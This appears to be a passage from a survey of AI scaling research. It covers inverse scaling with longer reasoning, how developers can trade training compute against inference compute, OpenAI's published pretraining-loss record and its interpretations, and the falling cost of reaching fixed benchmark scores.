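Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models do worse as they reason more. In the controlled set-up, they varied reasoning length by asking for a larger or smaller budget. In the natural set-up, they let the model answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length.

The simplest tasks were trivial counting questions with distractions. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. In both set-ups, Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect without reasoning and fell to 85–90% with long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the natural set-up. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and when the distractions were Python code it improved with a larger budget. But when a trivial question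 resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, o3 tended to apply that puzzle's complicated solution.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples with real grades largely fixed this. In logic-grid puzzles, where many clues must hold at once, the results depended on how reasoning length was set. When no length was requested, longer reasoning was less accurate for every model shown in detail, but requesting longer reasoning gave mixed results. The team found no decline in accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

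The controlled results are better evidence that extra reasoning does harm, since the natural ones may partly reflect attempts that grew long because they went wrong early. The same problem affects a follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which ranked five answers by length. When the prompt contained misleading passages, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy for every model and test. Without those passages, accuracy fell on two tests and rose on two as reasoning got longer.

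Tests that switch reasoning on and off in the same model give a more favourable picture of 2026 systems. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical events, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 49% to 61%. GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model also gained at least 7 percentage points. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gained about 3 points overall, but Opus 4.6 gained 33 points on questions about what a speaker means and lost 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word.

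More reasoning effort can also make little difference or slightly lower the score. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models can work out what context-dependent words refer to. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy rose from 0.16 without reasoning to 0.94 at its highest setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.97 at its low setting, for about a twentieth of the price, and slightly less at its high one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower at its highest setting than at the one below it. 2026 models still show inverse scaling, but in these tests it appears only on certain kinds of question or as small drops near the highest effort settings.

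### Whether one curve fits several models

A scaling law for reasoning length would be most useful if researchers could fit it on some models and apply it to others. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) comes closest to this. It gave diagram problems to nine models in 14 configurations and found the answer size at which each was right half the time. That size grew by a factor of about 1,700 for every tenfold increase in tokens. The 95% interval runs from roughly 130 to 25,000, so the upward trend is clear but its slope is very uncertain. The measure also applies only to problems whose answers can be made increasingly large. In another experiment, with strict token caps, part of the gain came from more answers finishing within the limit.

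*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared several curves for predicting accuracy in runs with different token caps. An S-curve predicted held-out results better than the power law used in earlier work. Accuracy stayed near zero until the cap approached the length a solution needs, rose sharply, then levelled off. The midpoint of the curve can be read as the median solution length. This explains why the constants can't carry over to other models or problem sets, since solution length depends on both.

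Other results support this. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 was already flat at 256 tokens of reasoning, the smallest budget tested, while accuracy on AIME never stabilized. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

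The relationship between answer length and accuracy also differs between models on the same problems. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to MATH-500 by length. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy peaked at 93% among answers of below-average length and fell to 44% in the longest tenth. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest tenth still scored 84%, only a few percentage points below its peak. Harder problems draw longer answers, so the fall for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show that length caused the errors.

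Token count may be a poor measure of useful work. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) counted the tokens for which a model's internal prediction still changed substantially in its later layers. The share of such tokens tracked accuracy much better than length did, across GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), models often reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. Stopping them at their first correct answer would have given higher accuracy than letting them finish, but this requires already knowing the answer.

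*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a scaling curve for a whole system, including the prompt, the stopping rule and the way the system chooses an answer, and doesn't require the curve to rise. Under that definition, changing the stopping rule produces a new curve even if the model and the problems stay the same.

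## Dividing compute between training and inference

Before training a model, a developer can choose how much compute to spend on training and how much to spend on each answer. The best split depends on how much extra inference compute it takes to make up for less training.

### Training against search in Hex

Jones (2021) made an early measurement in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, training about 200 neural networks to play Hex. In this board game, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The networks learned with AlphaZero, an algorithm that improves by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the network evaluates every position, or node, that the search reaches, so the number of nodes sets the inference compute. Jones trained with 64 nodes per move and tested with 1 to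 512.

The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. He could set perfect play at zero Elo because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. In the middle of the compute range, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute cut the search needed for the same rating by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node.

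This exchange rate relates multiples of training and search compute, not absolute numbers of operations. Searching 15 times more for one move takes far fewer operations than training ten times longer, but the extra search has to be repeated at every move. Jones had expected test-time compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and explained the result by noting that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

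Hex is a favourable case because its rules are exact, so the search explores only legal moves, and every finished game has an undisputed winner. A language model's reasoning can contain false steps, and often there is no reliable way to check the final answer. Jones also cautioned that the smooth trends might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar trends for Connect Four and Pentago, but only for training compute, and both games also have exact rules.

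### How far the exchange goes

In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far developers could use several techniques to trade training compute against inference compute. Their work predates reasoning models, and it excludes chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its steps) because they found too little data on it.

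| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-training a smaller model | 16 times | 5 times |
| Tree search in Hex | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning (removing parameters and retraining) | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Repeated sampling, costly verification | 10 times | 28 times |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

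The last row is extrapolated from results for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, over twice the range of the data. Coverage levelled off in a similar data set for mathematics, so Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the largest figures. The row above also uses AlphaCode but allows only ten submissions per problem, so a filter has to choose which candidates to submit, and its mistakes limit the gain.

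They also repeated the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate changes with skill, so the rate of 15 to 10 describes only part of the skill range. For weak players, ten times more training could replace about 40 times more search. Near perfect play, it took 40 times more training to replace 13 times more search, because larger networks alone couldn't reach perfection, and at perfect play the trade-off disappeared.

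Studies of language models give similar rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that one group of models needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA's hardest subset, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute would be smaller if the models with less training compute also had fewer parameters. If size and data were scaled equally, they would have about a third of the parameters and use about 4.5 times as much inference compute. The comparison groups different models by training compute, so other differences between them may contribute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on the two older studies for a rule of thumb that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times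 more pretraining.

### The argument for similar budgets

Erdil's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, published by Epoch AI, uses these rates to argue that a developer should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training compute lets it serve equally good answers with a tenth of the inference compute, its total falls from 101 units to 20. Similarly, a company that spends nearly all its compute on training can reduce its total by training less and using more inference.

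More generally, let T be training compute and I the total inference compute over the model's life. Suppose 1% more training allows r percent less inference at the same quality. The total then changes by 1% of T − rI, so at the minimum

T = r·I

and training gets a share r/(1 + r). At r = 1 the two budgets are equal. At r = 2 training gets two thirds. One budget should be ten times the other only if r is above 10 or below 0.1.

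The argument therefore depends on r being near 1 around the developer's actual choice, but not over the whole range. Dividing the inference column of the table above by the training column, in orders of magnitude, gives an r between about 0.6 and 2. These are averages over each technique's full span, within which r can vary a lot. A compute-optimal model can be made slightly smaller with almost no extra training compute, so r starts very high and falls as over-training continues. In the earlier serving example, based on Chinchilla's refitted formula, inference takes 27% of lifetime compute when the model serves 1 trillion tokens and 78% when it serves 100 trillion. Training and inference compute stay within a factor of four of each other across this hundredfold range of demand, which supports Erdil's conclusion as a rough guide.

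Erdil thought that if the conclusion failed, it would most likely be because the trade-offs had run out. If a company has already shrunk its model as far as it can and demand keeps growing, inference will come to take up most of its compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the usable range of the trade-off at "often a few orders of magnitude". Like the serving calculation by Sardana and colleagues, this calculation takes demand and model quality as given.

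Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, drop the assumption of fixed quality. In their model, a monopolist chooses model size, training data and the number of tokens to sell, and customers pay more per token for a better model. They make the simplifying assumption that extra data is useless unless the model grows too, so the most profitable model never uses more training data than its size calls for. This seems to contradict the case for over-training, which depends on substituting extra data for model size. By their own calculation, Chinchilla's formula allows some substitution between the two.

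### Training, attempts and questions together

When a model makes several attempts at each question, its lifetime compute is approximately

C = 6ND + 2N·t·k·Q

where t is the number of tokens per attempt, k the number of attempts per question and Q the number of questions. The developer looks for the N, D and k that reach a target success rate with the least C. This leaves out the prompts and the verifier.

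Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 70 billion parameters solves 61% of questions in one attempt. A model with 10 billion parameters has a 10% chance of solving each question per attempt, or 15% if it trains on five times as much text. Assume also that all questions are equally hard, attempts are independent, each attempt takes 2,000 tokens, and a verifier makes no mistakes and uses no compute. The smaller model then has a 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% chance of solving a question within nine attempts, or a 62% chance within six attempts if it trains on the extra text.

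| Model | Training compute | Attempts | Compute per question | Total for 1 billion questions | Total for 10 billion questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 8.7 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.8 × 10²³ | 9 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 billion parameters, 7 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²³ | 6 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 6.6 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

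With a billion questions, the briefly trained small model uses the least total compute. Beyond about 2.8 billion questions, the over-trained small model uses the least, because saving three attempts per question outweighs the compute spent on extra training.

A verifier can easily overturn this. If a scoring model with 70 billion parameters reads each attempt once, nine attempts add 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per question, nine times the operations the large model uses to answer. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, lists such omitted costs as one of three recurring problems in the literature. The other two are counting a question as solved before anything has chosen an answer, and giving the system information it would lack in real use.

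### Joint train-to-test laws

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts and colleagues fitted scaling laws that include both training and repeated sampling. They used 85 of the models that Porian and colleagues trained and added 21 over-trained ones. The models had 5 million to 901 million parameters and were trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They were tested on eight tasks simple enough for models of this size, such as predicting the last word of a passage, answering school science questions and recalling capital cities.

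They set two separate budgets, 6ND for training and 2Nk for inference, and fitted

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where L is now the average negative logarithm of coverage. With both budgets fixed, a model half the size gets twice the training tokens and twice the attempts. Setting the slope to zero, as in the derivation of Chinchilla's optimum, gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The last term is new. It penalizes larger models because they get fewer attempts, so the optimal N is smaller. Using more training text improves every attempt without increasing the compute each one needs.

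Roberts and colleagues extrapolated to training budgets of 10²⁵ operations, with an inference budget equal to one pass through Chinchilla for each token. The predicted optimal model was far smaller and more over-trained than one given the same training budget at 20 tokens per parameter. This is partly because they kept the inference budget fixed. Under the formula, the best model size then approaches a ceiling as training compute grows, and nearly all further training compute goes into text. A developer who raised both budgets together would get a less extreme answer. Under a second version of the law, which models the spread of difficulty across questions, the optimal model was even more over-trained.

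The prediction was tested at a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations. The best over-trained model beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks. On last-word prediction, a 37-million-parameter model reached 49.9% coverage, compared with 27.3% for a 455-million-parameter model. By the budget formulas, the smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and got 27 attempts, while the larger one got about two attempts. On five of the tasks, the best conventional model was the largest in the collection, with 901 million parameters and only about five training tokens per parameter, so the comparison wasn't always with a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

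The over-trained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had training sets, though the recommended ratio became somewhat less extreme. After fine-tuning on the answers alone, the best over-trained model scored 66.8% on science exam questions, compared with 57.6% for the conventional one. The experiments used small models tuned to individual tasks and did not include reinforcement learning or long reasoning.

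The results apply only to coverage, which Roberts and colleagues calculated from the probability each model gave to the correct answer, without generating attempts or using a verifier. Emadi accepts the allocation for that measure but notes that it omits the compute needed to pick the successful attempt. The law also has no term for answer length, which matters a great deal for reasoning models.

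*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on hard math and programming problems, counting attention and memory traffic as well as the 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. Attention compute and memory traffic grow with the square of answer length, and small models save less at inference than the 2N rule implies. The 32-billion-parameter model has over 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its key-value cache for 32,000 tokens is only 2.3 times as large (8 gigabytes compared with 3.5).

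With these overheads included, it was better to increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before adding longer reasoning or more attempts. In another model family the threshold was about 7 billion. Sadhukhan and colleagues compared finished models, so they did not test how long to train each size. But their results suggest that the optimum moves back toward larger models when each attempt uses tens of thousands of tokens. Attention methods that read only part of the cache would weaken this effect.

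### Where substitution fails

Extra attempts help little on problems the model almost never solves. In the worked example, every question had a 10% success rate. If instead half had a rate of 20% and the other half zero, the average for one attempt would still be 10%, but nine attempts would solve only 43% of the questions, and more attempts could never raise that above half. Very low rates are nearly as bad, since a question with a one-in-a-million success rate takes a million attempts on average to solve. This fits the equal-compute comparison by Snell and colleagues, in which the larger model was usually better on the hardest questions.

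**Tasks without a reliable verifier.** If a checker passes a share T of correct attempts and a share F of wrong ones, and a model is right with probability p, then the accuracy of the answers it returns is at most

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)·(F/T))

as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives. Suppose the checker in the worked example passes every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones. The briefly trained small model can then never exceed 53%, well short of the large model's 61%. The over-trained one can reach 64%. More training raises this ceiling and more attempts don't. For weak models the ceiling is lower still, given the higher rate of false positives that Stroebl and colleagues measured.

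Spending more compute on checking answers doesn't always help. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a single check accepts most of the wrong answers three times out of four. A majority vote over many checks then accepts those answers every time, which lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 56% to 50%.

A better selector can improve accuracy more than extra attempts, though. Emadi compares two ways to use 12 units of compute on a problem with a 20% success rate per attempt. With ten attempts and a selector that picks a correct answer 65% of the time when there is one, accuracy is 58%. With six attempts and a selector that uses more compute but picks a correct answer 95% of the time when there is one, accuracy is 70%.

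**Limits on waiting time.** Separate attempts can run in parallel on different chips, but each step in a long chain of reasoning must wait for the previous one. At 200 tokens a second, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes over eight minutes. Deadlines also affect repeated sampling. If the small model in the example makes its attempts one at a time and stops at the first success, it needs an average of 6.1 attempts instead of nine. It then uses less compute per question than the large model, but some users have to wait for nine attempts in a row.

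Reasoning at inference helps models recall facts they have stored more than it helps them supply facts they haven't. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it without reasoning when given the preceding text from the article. Reasoning let models trained for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts they had not stored, the figure was at most 20%, and some of those successes may have been inferences or educated guesses. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning helps with simple factual questions, partly because writing down related facts leads the model to the right one.

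However, longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found no consistent gain on questions that depend on recalling facts. Some models made more false statements when they reasoned longer, mainly because they attempted more questions.

This limit matters most for small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, so for the strongest models the main problem was recall, at least for facts in Wikipedia. A search tool can supply a missing fact, but only by giving the model new information. Emadi describes a case in which compute alone can never be enough. Two quantities rise and fall together,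 and the data fit equally well whether the first causes the second or the reverse. Only an experiment or outside knowledge can settle which is true.

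## Records from frontier systems

Successive commercial models differ at once in size, data, training method, reinforcement learning and answer length, and their developers disclose few of these details. Records of such models show how much frontier systems have improved, but not which changes caused the improvement.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure, so that they could agree on limits to the pace of progress. There are 13 models in the record. OpenAI measured each as a base model, before any reinforcement learning, on the same held-out sample of its own code. It reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the average loss per token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes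 Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

All of these are far below the irreducible loss of 1.69 in Chinchilla's formula. They can be lower because the text and tokenizers are different, and code is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

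Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year after, 7.1 times as fast.

The factor of seven is approximate. METR's range is four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. The early decline was also very uneven. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the slow trend's rate, and a long plateau followed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost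 three years apart.

### Why a slowdown would have been less surprising

With a balanced split, the loss above E falls as C^(−0.18) in the refitted Chinchilla formula. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year, the average since 2010, the loss above E shrinks by about 23% a year. Starting from 0.40 above E, the loss would fall by 0.09 in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.05 in the third, so the decline slows even though compute grows at a steady rate. A sevenfold acceleration requires much faster growth in compute, or a change in something the formula holds fixed, such as the data or the training method.

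Over the whole period since GPT-4, though, the fall is not especially large. Nobody outside OpenAI knows E for its code, but the same formula gives the growth in compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 under different assumptions:

| Assumed E | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 13 times |
| 0.60 | 41 times |
| 0.65 | 125 times |

Growth of 4.3-fold a year would have multiplied compute by about 165 between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and September 2026. This is only a rough check, because the exponents come from web text and 2022 methods. Still, it suggests that the timing of the improvement needs explaining more than its total size does, since very little of it came in the first three years and most came within months.

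That pattern fits an explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied this backlog to chips it already had, in a few overlapping training runs of increasing size. gw guesses that Spud and GPT-6.2 are five or six months apart. Outside estimates put a very large run at three to four months, which would leave time for another such run. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

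GPT-4.5 gives the backlog explanation some support. Mowshowitz notes that it was unusually large and has about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Part of the 2026 decline therefore only returned to a loss that OpenAI had already reached in early 2025 with a bigger model.

Better methods could also have sped up the decline without any change in the growth of compute. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, where progress roughly doubled in speed while training compute grew no faster than before. METR guessed that AI assistance with research was the main reason. But the estimate of progress uses an index of capabilities, not loss, and METR withheld details of the other factors that probably contributed. OpenAI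 wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining might come as soon as 2027, which would put much of any such effect in the future.

Readers can't separate the effects of compute and methods in the published chart, because a method that halves the compute needed for a given loss has the same effect as twice the compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would show whether the models lie on one curve or the curve has moved. It wouldn't show how OpenAI divided the compute between parameters and tokens, so the record is no evidence for or against a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

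### Could the acceleration be a measurement error?

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, equally good predictions of the same code would give a loss about 5% higher. At GPT-4's level that is 0.045, enough to hide two years of progress at the slow rate. An uncorrected change could make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it could not create a bend in February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again around then.

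The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Since every model is scored on the same text, the differences between models are less noisy than the individual scores, but some models may score well on a small sample of one company's code for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artifact of measurement, and pointed out that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. A model that has seen more code would predict OpenAI's code better even if it had improved at nothing else.

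Ivanov partly tests this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the base-model losses of 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all dating from after the models' training cutoffs. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the main result. For those models, a test on code is a fair substitute for a broader one. But OpenAI may have shifted its training data toward code more sharply than open-model developers did, and only OpenAI could rule that out, by publishing losses on other text.

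In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling study and now chief science officer of Anthropic, published Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. If a general breakthrough in pretraining had caused OpenAI's whole bend, Anthropic's curve should have bent sharply too. Its weaker bend suggests that much of OpenAI's was specific to OpenAI, as the backlog explanation implies.

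### Gains that do not appear in the loss

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) warns that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Techkoll reports Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability and almost no change in loss. The measure of capability was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale.

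According to a statement by OpenAI listed on overfeed.news, chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity either. Compute used to answer a question can therefore raise a benchmark score a great deal without changing the loss that the training laws predict.

GPT-4o and o3 have similar pretraining losses but very different scores on AIME problems. OpenAI released them about a year apart, in 2024 and 2025, during the plateau and after the change of tokenizer, and the slow trend would put only about 0.02 between their losses. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems, by the figure OpenAI gave when it announced o1, while o3 reached about 88% at the end of the training chart that Ord examined. Nearly all of that gain must have come after pretraining. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning at a fixed answer length from the effect of longer answers, since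 o3 had both.

Ivanov estimated the size of such gains across 19 open models, which had 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's tokenizer-adjusted loss. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that progress (interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss.

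The formula fits well (R² = 0.90), but release date is a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning, answer length and any training aimed at the benchmarks. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Still, it suggests that loss is a useful measure of only about half of recent progress.

### Two trends that bend at different times

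OpenAI's capability scores also accelerated, but earlier than Anthropic's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, compares ECI trends by company. The slope for OpenAI's best models roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and the slope for Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist reads both as the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. METR instead guesses that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. The data are sparse, and both reinforcement learning and AI assistance could have contributed.

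Epoch AI notes that, in the same few months as the earlier acceleration, developers used more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning. Three of Epoch AI's four measures of capability accelerated. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting.

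OpenAI's two records are therefore hard to reconcile. In 2024 capability accelerated while the loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall faster, but neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching acceleration. METR expected some connection between loss and capability because a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

In a note of 5 December 2026, described by Techkoll, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich propose that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Getting better at this could raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models could therefore have improved at a steady rate even if the gains came mainly from better use of tokens during the plateau and mainly from lower loss in 2026. Both capability indices would reflect the combined improvement because they let models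 use output tokens flexibly.

This is a hypothesis, and METR describes such notes as unfinished research that gets less review than its reports and doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view. Researchers could test the idea by making every model answer within the same small number of tokens. If it is right, scores under that limit should have been nearly flat during the plateau and risen faster in 2026. Another possibility is that the indices hide the break. Their units depend on a statistical model of benchmark results, so equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability, and a straight line is weak evidence of steady progress.

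### More compute per answer

The clearest records of the effect of inference compute hold the model fixed, as OpenAI's inference curve for o1 did. A later result allows a similar comparison on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, using 172 times as much compute. The extra compute roughly halved the failure rate, and the score rose by about five percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. The two scores separate the effect of compute from the effect of a better model, but they are too few to determine a curve.

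Most headline results don't allow that separation. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, which is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for one agent. The task suited a large search because a computer could check the proof, whereas in most fields it is harder to select the right answer. But this was one run at one budget, with a new model. In OpenAI's record, major mathematical results also begin at a loss of about 0.76, much lower than GPT-4's. No one can tell from this whether 1,000 agents would have failed, or whether 10,000 copies of an older model would have succeeded. The run shows what a strong model can do with a very large budget, but it doesn't add a point to a scaling curve.

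Evaluators face the same difficulty when agents do better with more money. In METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham surveyed ways to compare such agents in July 2026. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the time horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

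A reader's comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests a way to test how much of such a trend comes from greater spending on inference compute. The test compares the doubling time of the horizon with that of the cost per task. At 3.6 months per doubling, tasks get about ten times longer each year, so developers would be relying on ever larger budgets only if the cost per task grew more than tenfold a year. Redwood Research's own view, as given in the title, is that this mostly isn't happening.

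### The falling price of a fixed score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), from Epoch AI, tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Because the score is fixed, the fall must come from better models, cheaper computing or lower margins.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of o3, which at the start of 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts at a 725-fold decline. A thirteenfold decline each year would have given only about 47-fold over that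 time. The example is much closer to the pace for scores that the best models have only just reached. The cost of matching those scores falls by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows after about two years, according to *AI智力进入大降价时代* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese article on the report.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this, since the price of computing has fallen about a sixth as fast. The rest could come from smaller over-trained models, better training, shorter answers and more efficient serving, but prices don't show how much each contributed. The article also repeats Epoch AI's cautions that some developers may have trained models for these benchmarks and that three years is a short period for measuring a trend. If a model learned to do well on GPQA in particular, the price of that score could fall much faster than the price of useful scientific work.

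How much an expensive result matters depends on how fast costs fall. If they fall 13-fold a year, a score that takes ten times the normal budget today would take the normal budget in about 11 months. At 75-fold a year, it would take a little over six months. Ord's objection that the cost of long reasoning recurs with every answer still holds at any given time, but the cost of the same answer falls over time. The trend covers scores that some model has already reached, so it can't be used to predict when a larger budget will make a new score possible.
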